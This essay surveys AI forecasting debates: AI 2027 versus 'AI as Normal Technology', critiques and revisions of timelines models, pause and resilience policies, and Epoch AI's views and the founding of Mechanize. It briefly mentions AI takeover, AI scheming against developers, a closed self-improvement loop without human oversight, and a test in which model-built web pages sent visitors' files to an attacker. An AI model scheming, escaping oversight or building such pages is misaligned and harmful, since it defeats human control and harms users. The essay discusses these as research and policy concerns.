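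Adoption adds a further delay. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Electric power took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity figures, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work.

These examples are good evidence about hospitals, courts and factories, but weaker evidence about the inside of a single AI company, where *AI 2027* locates the danger. A company that uses its own model for its own research needs neither customers nor a regulator's approval, has staff who are keen to use it, and can score much of the work automatically. Narayanan and Kapoor give reasons why research methods might also improve slowly: researchers crowd around popular ideas, computing power is limited, and AI already helps with AI development without having caused a sudden jump in progress.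 They expect the share of automated research to rise gradually. But they have much less historical evidence for this part of their argument than for the part about adoption.

### Resilience or restriction

The two works also disagree about the point at which to stop a disaster. If a company might build an AI that nobody can control, governments have to act before that AI exists. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, or at least much slower AI development. They think companies are not on track to make an automated researcher safe, and that China could probably steal the method for training one.

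Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences downstream of the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot distinguish marketing from fraud, so they would rely on spam filters, safer browsers and trained staff. They would restrict dangerous materials and screen purchases to guard against biological weapons. The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey on epidemic risk also valued checks on DNA orders, but combined these checks with a rule that companies keep their leading models closed, which Narayanan and Kapoor would oppose.

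*AI as Normal Technology* uses the term "nonproliferation" for policies that limit who can have powerful AI, such as licences, export controls and bans on downloadable models. It predicts that these policies will fail because the knowledge is already widespread and training a given model keeps getting cheaper. It argues that they would also leave everyone dependent on a few companies, so that one stolen model or one shared flaw could do damage everywhere.

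Narayanan and Kapoor instead recommend resilience, meaning preparations that limit the damage from shocks nobody can predict. Many of these would help whether or not superintelligence arrives, including incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, early-warning systems and more technical expertise in government. Others would help if AI is a normal technology but would make a superintelligence harder to control. The main example is encouraging open models. They advise governments to pursue this second group cautiously and be ready to change course.

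No middle position on open models satisfies both sides. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a government that restricts open models gives up competition and outside safety research. If it encourages them and Kokotajlo is right, it cannot recall the models already released. A faster or slower capability trend would not settle the disagreement, because Narayanan and Kapoor's case does not depend on slow progress in methods.

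### titotal's critique of the timelines model

*AI 2027* owed much of its authority to the detailed research behind it. In June 2025 the pseudonymous writer titotal examined the timelines model and its code, and objected mainly to the model's accelerating curve.

If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less, the doublings take 4.5, 4.05, 3.65 months and so on. Infinitely many doublings take 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months in total, so the curve reaches an infinite time horizon in December 2028, whatever the horizon was at the start. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet had managed only 15-second tasks instead of 15-minute ones, the curve would reach ten working years with a delay of less than four months. With steady doubling, the delay would be more than two years. The forecast therefore depends far more on the assumed shape of the curve than on how good AI is today.

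The forecast also depends heavily on the 10% figure. With Lifland's ten-year requirement, the forecast date is June 2029 if each doubling takes 5% less time than the one before, and July 2027 if it takes 15% less. Lifland and Jurkovic had no data that could distinguish these cases, because they would look nearly the same over the few years METR had measured.

Lifland conceded several of titotal's other points. He agreed that a graph the team had shared on social media did not represent the model's typical output, and that the RE-Bench forecast was inconsistent with the time-horizon forecast. He also dropped an argument for acceleration based on the gap between companies' public and internal models, which he accepted was wrong. But he defended estimating the highest possible RE-Bench score by judgement, because the alternative was to fit no curve at all.

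Lifland and Jurkovic later disclosed a separate error that made the code overstate how much AI would speed up research on the way to a superhuman coder. In their example, AI should have made progress 1.87 times as fast at the halfway point, but the code used 3.06. Correcting the error delayed the median forecast by about nine months. They also added a warning that the forecast relied substantially on intuition, and said there was too little evidence to avoid relying on it.

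### Acting on a flawed model

titotal drew a practical conclusion as well. People were making serious life decisions because of what titotal considered a shoddy toy model attached to a work of fiction, and they would do better to choose plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. This is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to prefer policies that still help if their assumptions turn out to be wrong.

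Someone who works on AI governance accepted the technical criticism but rejected this conclusion. They argued that carrying on as before is also a bet on a model of the future, one that nobody has written down. They said the life changes, such as saving less or leaving university to work on AI safety, were mostly reversible. They added that there may be no policy plan that suits every future, because advocates should act very differently if powerful AI is three years away than if it is thirty years away.

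As an invented example, suppose a plan made for early AI is worth 10 if AI comes early and 1 if it comes late. A plan made for late AI is worth 1 if AI comes early and 6 if it comes late, and a compromise is worth 4 if AI comes early and 3 if it comes late. The early plan is best if the chance of early AI is above 36%, the late plan is best below that, and the compromise is never best. A rough forecast is then enough to choose between plans, unless it falls near 36%.

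The reply is right that rejecting a model doesn't remove the need to decide. But a flawed model helps only if its errors are too small to change the choice, and the accelerating curve could move the date by years. The harm from a wrong choice also depends on who makes it. A student who changes course too early can usually recover, but everyone bears the consequences when a government mistakenly restricts an industry. Narayanan and Kapoor list some policies that make sense for governments in both futures, though these are modest compared with a pause.

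### Later dates, then earlier ones

The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, has been unusually open in publishing its changes of mind. Its milestones have also changed. An automated coder is an AI that a company would choose to keep over its human programmers. The team defines a superhuman AI researcher, roughly, as AI that a company would rather rely on alone than have the world's best human researchers working without AI.

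| When | What changed | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Lifland's medians from the two methods move two years later, to 2029 and 2030 | Feedback on the model |
| April to November 2025 | Kokotajlo's median for highly advanced AI moves from 2028 to about 2030 | Progress slower than in the story |
| April 2026 | Automated coder: Kokotajlo moves from late 2029 to mid-2028, Lifland from early 2032 to mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons, Claude Opus 4.6, sales of coding agents |
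| August 2026 | Automated coder: Kokotajlo moves to November 2027, Lifland to January 2030 | New methods based on programmers' productivity and on revenue |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: the team's medians run from May to November 2027 | METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled |

News reports made the 2025 changes in forecasts look larger than they were. In January 2026, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* contrasted a new date for autonomous coding, the early 2030s, with 2027. But 2027 was the year used in the scenario. Lifland's own median had been 2030 from the start, so he had moved it by about two years. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the changes by date, including Kokotajlo's August 2025 move to the end of 2029 after a conversation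 with Greenblatt.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario with events and found that measured progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, AI would go from automated coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. The 65% estimate later rose to 75%, and by August to between 70% and 90%.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the turn towards earlier dates. METR's revised tasks showed faster growth, and Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 to 4 months. He also cut the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 impressed him. This second change is a judgement about what the measure means, which trend data could not have supplied. At four months per doubling, it alone brings the date forward by about six months.

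By August the team had come round to part of titotal's objection. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does, and that assumptions about acceleration can produce vastly different dates. They now preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. If s is that speed-up, their simple version assumes that s − 1 doubles at a steady rate:

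months to wait = doubling time × log₂((s needed − 1) / (s now − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated that programmers at AI companies were twice as fast with AI (s = 2), that s − 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20. Growth in s − 1 from 1 to 19 would take 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which gives May 2028. The answer to this equation does not become infinite at a built-in date, so the forecast again depends on the starting point. With a present speed-up of 1.04, which Kokotajlo treated as roughly the lowest plausible figure, the date moves to the spring of 2030. The data are no more reliable than before, because the faster estimates come largely from Anthropic's surveys of its own staff.

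### The forecast of November 2026

METR's assessment of Anthropic then changed the team's forecast dates more than any benchmark had. Lifland and colleagues inferred from it that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7, about five months earlier than in the AI 2027 scenario. Less than three months before, the chance of this happening by November had been under 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model. He had also put only a 50% chance on a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Now every member of the team expected one in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development, and each put the chance of AI that could automate all office work arriving before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

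They checked this with several simple extrapolations. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line gave July or September 2027, Anthropic's figures on automated tasks gave late 2027, and staff reports of their own speed-up gave mid-2028. The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the methods rely on METR's estimate or on data from the same company.

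The team also kept only those runs of its existing model that matched METR's figure, and these gave a median of February 2027. The weakness of this method is that the model had given very low odds to what the team believed had happened, and the remaining runs had the most aggressive assumptions. If the true acceleration is 1.3, which METR would not find surprising, many of the discarded runs become plausible again. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong with the model but reached no strong conclusion.

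Other people's dates moved as well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, saw a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months and called for a pause. He also reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030. Many others remained sceptical. Naam found that the story's time horizons were 111 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 114 times as long as Google's. This does not directly contradict METR, because a company's staff can work much faster even if the reliable help they get from AI is short, but it counts against the curve that the story used.

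Two years of moving these dates earlier and later changed how soon the team wanted governments to act more than what it wanted them to do. In July 2026, when its dates had moved earlier but were still less dramatic, the team published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it called the least bad plan it knew of. In August it added proposals for regulating American companies. In its November update, the team called much more urgently for a pause or a slower pace, but it pointed to the international agreement in the July plan.

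### What counts as evidence for normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor publish no medians, so changes in their views are harder to track. Interest in their essay rose when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025. They rejected this support, writing in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that anyone GPT-5 had moved towards their view might not have understood it, since the view does not depend on how good the next model is.

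That is consistent, but it means that impressive models cannot count against them, though other observations could. According to a commenter in the forum discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan has said he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay also predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting events such as elections. That prediction could fail soon, since the best AI forecasters have almost caught up with professionals.

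In September 2026, Narayanan responded to a chart from Anthropic that showed AI taking over a growing share of its research tasks. He did not think it showed that an intelligence explosion was close. He argued that a company can hand tasks to AI without automating the whole process, and that automating the process need not make progress faster. He cited software as a precedent, where AI already wrote nearly all the code for many teams, but they still needed engineers and released new versions only moderately faster. He expected people to keep the work that is hardest to specify, which would continue to limit the pace.

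He wrote this two months before METR's assessment, which bears directly on one step in his argument. If METR is right, automation at Anthropic sped up progress by more than he would have expected from the software precedent. He could answer, as he says in the same note, that real progress in research becomes clear only in retrospect, while productivity is visible at once. METR also relied partly on benchmarks, which he has long considered a poor guide to usefulness, and readers can't settle the matter from the redacted evidence.

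His policy advice did change. The 2025 essay favoured regulating how people use AI over how companies develop it, except for transparency rules. In the September note, he wrote that the danger would come from a closed loop in which AI improves itself without enough human oversight, and that such a loop was a more important and tractable target for regulation than compute thresholds. He considered the human bottleneck a good thing because it keeps people in control, and he expects AI research to keep depending on people. Kokotajlo could support the same proposal because he expects that dependence to end.

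This built on a joint essay the two teams published in Asterisk in November 2025, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleague Thomas Larsen still expected AI to transform the world radically within a decade, while Narayanan and Kapoor still expected gradual change. But they agreed that existing benchmarks would probably soon saturate, that strong artificial general intelligence would not be a normal technology if it were built and deployed in the near future, and that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion. They also agreed on transparency, auditing and reporting. The essay worked better than attempts to make forecasters converge, probably because neither side had to accept the other's dates.

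### Readers in government

*AI 2027* reached an unusually large audience for a forecast. Nearly a million people visited its website in the first weeks, and Lawfare, which covers law and national security, interviewed Kokotajlo and Lifland about it. The American vice president, JD Vance, told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read it. When Douthat asked whether the United States could pause AI development if necessary, Vance said he did not know, partly because China might not pause and the United States could then lose the race.

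The AI Futures Project lists testimony by Kokotajlo on 30 September 2026 to the Senate subcommittee responsible for disaster management. The World Bank hosts slides by Narayanan on his and Kapoor's argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, which distinguish inventing a method from spreading its use. These records show that both works received attention, but not that either changed an official's decision.

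*Powerless Predictions* (Leicht, May 2025) argued that this is what usually happens to such work. People who forecast AI well and people who lobby for AI policy were often close colleagues, but almost nobody used the forecasts to plan political strategy. Advocates pushed for safety rules in 2023 without preparing for what their community's forecasts implied. AI became more valuable, and governments lost interest in safety summits. The safety cause became associated with one political party, and the next president repealed the executive order on AI. Compute thresholds became less precise, which Leicht thinks contributed to the veto of SB 1047.

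He thinks that opportunities to pass AI laws open suddenly, after a scandal or a wave of job losses, and close again quickly. To use one, an organisation must have a proposal ready and already be known for caring about the issue. He therefore advises each organisation to bet on one prediction. On this advice, a group that expects job losses first would ally with unions now, even though it may become irrelevant if a security crisis comes first. Many groups making different bets would together cover more futures than many groups hedging in the same way.

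This is a useful answer to the argument over flawed models, because the movement as a whole can be robust even if some of its plans are not. It depends on funders supporting groups that will probably miss their opportunity, and on those groups being able to predict politics, which is a different skill from extrapolating benchmarks. Leicht's examples of failure are mostly political surprises that a better time-horizon model would not have predicted. By November 2026 the AI Futures Project had done some of the work he found missing. When METR's estimate appeared, the team already had an international plan and a set of domestic proposals.

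## Epoch AI and its staff's differing views on speed

Epoch AI, a research non-profit founded in 2022, produces many of the figures that forecasters, regulators and campaigners argue over. Its staff have studied the trends more closely than almost anyone, but they disagree about whether faster AI development would be good. One co-founder left to work on AI safety, and another to start a company that aims to automate all jobs.

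### What Epoch publishes and who pays for it

Epoch began by collecting data on AI models and the compute used to train them. More recently, it has used satellite images and building permits to estimate how much computing power data centres will have and when. It also runs the capability index, develops benchmarks and publishes a short analysis most weeks. Epoch AI (2026) counted 107 notable mentions of its work in the media and in reports during 2025, twice as many as the year before. It had 21 full-time staff.

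Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, has said that reliable evidence about AI should raise the standard of debate and decisions elsewhere. *The Epoch AI Researcher Trying to Glimpse the Future of AI* (Henshall, 2024) had already described his mission as bringing rigour to predictions about AI. In *What is Epoch?* (2025), Sevilla wrote that he would not agree with every decision Epoch's work informs, but that people who know more make better decisions on average. He described the staff as split on whether advancing AI will benefit society, and the organisation as "decidedly neutral". Epoch will take on projects that speed up or slow down AI, as long as their main purpose is public understanding.

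Epoch AI does not lobby or recommend policies, though it may point out what a policy would do. Sevilla gives the example of a compute threshold. Epoch might estimate how many developers the threshold would cover, and add that keeping that number small would require raising the threshold. Legislators would still decide whether they want the number to be small.

People with very different aims use Epoch's results. The AI Futures Project used Epoch's index for the recent rate of software progress in a forecasting model. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) uses Epoch's estimates in the timeline analysis that guides its AI grants. Google DeepMind applies the method behind the index to its unreleased models. A researcher who follows federal policy in Washington said all camps trust Epoch. Epoch chose these testimonials, but the range of users is still impressive.

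Epoch AI is neutral on policy, but it has financial interests in the AI industry. Google DeepMind commissioned the paper behind the index, as well as a report that extrapolated AI trends to 2030. OpenAI commissioned the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and was the only AI company with access to it. Epoch told contributors about OpenAI's funding only if they asked, which Sevilla later called a mistake. Epoch AI's *Our Funding* also discloses that it invests part of its money in chip and AI stocks, so that it will have more to spend in the scenarios where its work matters most. This is a sensible hedge, but it means Epoch gains when investors become more optimistic about AI, and its charts may influence them. The best protection against bias is that most of the data are public, so others can check them.

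### Sevilla's growing scepticism

In early 2025, someone on the forum LessWrong asked why an Epoch podcast had discussed AI replacing workers within five to ten years without hinting at any danger. Sevilla replied, in a personal capacity, that he took AI risk seriously and had helped to start Epoch partly to get evidence about it. But over the previous two years he had become more sceptical, because of how society had reacted to AI, because he had taken part in several risk evaluations, and because AI had developed more gradually than he expected ten years earlier. He now worried less about a violent AI takeover than about concentration in AI development and how humans would keep their wealth in the very long term.

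Only the last of his three reasons is something Epoch measures, and progress can be gradual but still fast if the trend is steep and has no sudden jumps. Bogaart and colleagues reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored above even the faster trend for reasoning models, though they cautioned that it was a single data point. Someone reassured by slow progress in 2025 should be less reassured now, but those who were reassured by the absence of a sudden jump might not need to change their minds.

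Sevilla also explained why Epoch's managers had chosen not to write about risk or try to measure it publicly. They disagreed about risk among themselves, thought the subject would alienate readers who doubted the danger, and considered the evidence too weak. Some people had urged Epoch to build influence first and speak about risk later. Sevilla rejected this and said Epoch would write more about risk only if it had better evidence or tools.

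One critic replied that listeners may take silence about risk as a sign that well-informed people are not worried. Others thought the podcast's small audience already knew the arguments and that a warning in every episode would be preachy. Both points are reasonable, and they show why an organisation that informs people about AI can't be neutral simply by leaving risk out.

By November 2026 Epoch was publishing on at least one specific danger. In its test of GLM 5.3, web pages the model built could read files on a visitor's computer through Firefox and send them to an attacker. The attack did not work in Chrome, but Bogaart and colleagues expect such attacks to increase as more capable downloadable models appear. Publishing this result fits the standard Sevilla had set, because his staff had measured the danger themselves, but it is not evidence that he has changed his mind about a takeover.

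He explained his views more fully in April 2025, in a post on X. He expected AI to automate nearly all of society by about 2045, thought there was a 15% chance that this would be bad for humans overall, and on balance supported faster development. He said he selfishly wanted his friends and family to benefit, and that for some older relatives it could matter a great deal whether explosive growth came in 10 years or 20. He would refuse to wait 100 years to cut the risk from 15% to 1%, but would seriously consider waiting that long for a hundredfold reduction. He stressed that nobody was likely to face this choice, and that it should not be his alone to make.

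Some critics said that people whose work affects everyone should be impartial, just as a politician should not favour their own mother when voting on a law. Sevilla's defenders answered that faster AI could hardly help his relatives without helping everyone else. They read him as prioritising people alive now over people not yet born, which is a common view. But older people have more to gain from speed than children do, so concern for one's own relatives could still affect the judgement.

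Sevilla's June 2025 essay set out Epoch's position without revisiting his own estimates, and Epoch's January 2026 report did not revisit them either. His personal statements therefore date from well before METR's assessment of Anthropic. He had called his beliefs brittle and said he often changed his mind, so these statements are best read as his views in early 2025.

### The founding of Mechanize

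In April 2025, Epoch co-founder Tamay Besiroglu and two Epoch researchers, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, announced Mechanize, a company that would build simulated workplaces, benchmarks and training data to train AI to do entire jobs through reinforcement learning. Dyos (2025), in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*, reported that the company described its market as wages of about $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide.

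The founders did not expect superintelligence within a few years. In an Epoch AI podcast, Erdil gave a median of about 35 years until economic growth stays above 5% a year, and guessed that Barnett would say 15 or 20. Barnett described himself as more conservative than Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Erdil favours speed even though his timelines are long, whereas Daniel Kokotajlo of *AI 2027* has short timelines and favours caution.

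The founders promised explosive growth, much higher living standards, and goods nobody can yet imagine. They thought the case for an AI catastrophe was weak, so they saw delay mostly as a loss. Barnett also expected most of AI's value to come from broad automation rather than from "geniuses in a data center". One critic, otherwise fairly relaxed about the company, doubted that anyone could separate the two, because AI able to automate the whole economy would also speed up the race to superhuman AI researchers.

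Besiroglu argued that wages would rise because people would become more valuable in roles that AI cannot perform. This fits poorly with the aim of automating all work, which would leave no such roles. Besiroglu also argued that people receive income from rents, dividends and government welfare. Rents and dividends would support people who own assets, but everyone else would depend on what governments chose to pay, which is close to Sevilla's worry about wealth.

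Holly Elmore, who heads the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor, according to Dyos. Other critics had supported Epoch because they thought its work would help reduce AI risk, and felt that their support had instead trained people to speed AI up. One brought up refunds. In early 2023 Epoch was raising money to last until September 2025, so it might have spent donations after its leaders' views changed.

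Epoch's defenders replied that it had never been a safety organisation, that donors had received the research they paid for, and that the three founders had long been openly sceptical of AI risk. Staff had also left to work on AI safety. Co-founder Marius Hobbhahn started Apollo Research, which tests whether AI systems scheme against their developers. Some people also doubted that one startup among many could noticeably speed up AI.

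Going by what is publicly known about Epoch's promises to donors, the replies largely answer the charge of betrayal. The charge of harm remains unanswered, because a project can make the world more dangerous even if the people behind it sincerely believe in it.

Measuring AI is also hard to separate from improving it. Tasks that a computer can mark can also be used to train AI, as Kwa acknowledged about METR's tasks, so people who learn to build benchmarks also learn to build training material. Sevilla accepted that FrontierMath had plausibly sped up AI development, but thought the gain in public understanding was worth it. A donor who wanted trend data without helping to speed up AI might prefer to fund the tracking of data centres, though investors also use that information.

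### Pausing whatever the date

Elmore takes the opposite position to the Mechanize founders. In a forum essay in 2025, she argued that people concerned about AI talk far too much about timelines. In her view, the risk had been too high and too close for at least two years, so it was time to work on solutions. She proposes an indefinite pause on the most advanced models until it is safe to continue. She argued that a plan that changes with every new forecast is too fragile, whereas a pause makes sense across a wide range of timelines.

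She had also seen people react badly to new forecasts. Some dropped projects whose impact would have peaked in 2029 and spent months looking for faster ones, which were often worse. They treated the median date as a deadline, although there is an even chance that AI arrives later. A project can also do good before its peak.

Several readers agreed that small revisions rarely matter but thought large differences do. If the most important decisions come before January 2029, the current US administration will make them, so campaigners need allies among Republicans. A student deciding whether to start a doctorate needs to know whether there is time to finish it, and a funder needs to know how quickly to spend. Technical researchers need to know whether the dangerous models will resemble today's. Elmore accepted that career planning was one of the better uses of timelines but did not think timelines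 should determine which policies to campaign for.

Timing could matter for a pause too. The researcher Carl Shulman has argued that pushing for one too early could spoil the chance of getting it when AI is improving fastest and a pause would do the most good. Elmore answered that nobody can time a campaign so precisely, and that people will respond better to a frightening incident if they already know the idea. Another reader cited research on American presidents, who tend to gain influence, not use it up, when they win votes in Congress, but this is weak evidence about campaigners who have yet to win anything. Elmore's policy may suit many timelines, but it would be worse if dangerous AI is decades away, because people would give up the benefits of better models for years before a pause prevented any harm.

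*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, makes the more modest request that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Someone unsure of the date can support this without deciding whether to use the tools now.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reaches nearly the same immediate conclusion as Elmore, but does so by comparing the time needed for safety with the US lead over China. He thinks that making superintelligence safe requires many years of slower development, far longer than the US lead. The United States could slow down alone if safety took one year and its lead were two, but it would need an agreement if safety took eight. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United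 States is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing.

Lifland was replying to Amodei, who called a pause both infeasible and undesirable. Amodei wrote that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that he believes people can build AI safely. The two disagree mainly about how long safety research will take and whether countries can cooperate, and a chart of AI capabilities can't show either.

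### Four parts of a view on speed

A view about how fast AI should develop combines judgements on four matters:

1. What AI will be able to do, and when.
2. How likely serious harm is, given those abilities.
3. How far a policy would reduce that harm, and at what cost.
4. How much weight to give to people alive now and to people not yet born.

Epoch's data bear mostly on the first. In an invented example, Ana and Ben agree on the first three and still reach opposite conclusions. Both think companies are about to build AI that could cure many diseases but has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and that a ten-year pause would lower that chance to 8%.

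The pause would delay the new medicine. If 60 million people die each year and the medicine could have saved half of them, the delay would lead to 300 million deaths over ten years. The pause would also make each of the 8 billion people alive two percentage points less likely to die in a catastrophe, which would save 160 million lives on average. Ana counts only people already alive. She opposes the pause because, by that count, it would lead to 140 million more deaths than it prevents.

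Ben also counts the 100 billion people who he thinks could be born later if humanity survives, and gives them equal weight. For him, the pause saves 2% of 108 billion lives, or 2.16 billion. After subtracting the 300 million, he is left with a gain of 1.86 billion, so he supports it. More generally, if w is the weight given to a future person and r is the reduction in risk, the net gain in billions of lives is:

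r × (8 + 100w) − 0.3

If r is 0.02, the pause is worthwhile when w is above 0.07, so Ben would support it even if he gave future people only a tenth of the weight of living ones. Ana counts every living person equally, so she isn't being selfish. Many philosophers would also question whether preventing someone's birth is a loss comparable to a death.

New evidence could still bring them together:

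| Risk after the pause | Net gain for Ana | Net gain for Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (no effect) | −300 million | −300 million |
| 8% | −140 million | +1,860 million |
| 6% | +20 million | +4,020 million |

Both would support the pause if research showed that it would lower the risk to 6%, and oppose it if research showed no effect. A steeper capability trend would not help them agree, because they already accept that the AI is about to arrive.

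In practice, people rarely agree on the first three matters, so their conclusions are a poor guide to their values. Someone who cares only about people alive today may want a pause because they think the danger is much greater than 10%. One of Sevilla's critics made this argument, telling him that anyone who loves their family should want to prevent superintelligence for at least a few years. Others who care about future generations may oppose a pause because they expect it to fail or to give the lead to a government they distrust.

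Sevilla's hypothetical choice is unusual because it isolates the fourth matter. Almost nobody alive today would benefit from a hundred-year wait, however much safer it made AI, so his willingness to consider one for a hundredfold reduction in risk suggests that he gives future people some weight. But cutting the risk from 15% to 1% removes 14 percentage points, and cutting it to 0.15% removes only 0.85 more. If he was weighing lives as Ana and Ben do, he must have been very close to indifferent between waiting and not waiting. More probably, he was reluctant to sacrifice the people he knows for anything short of near-certain safety.
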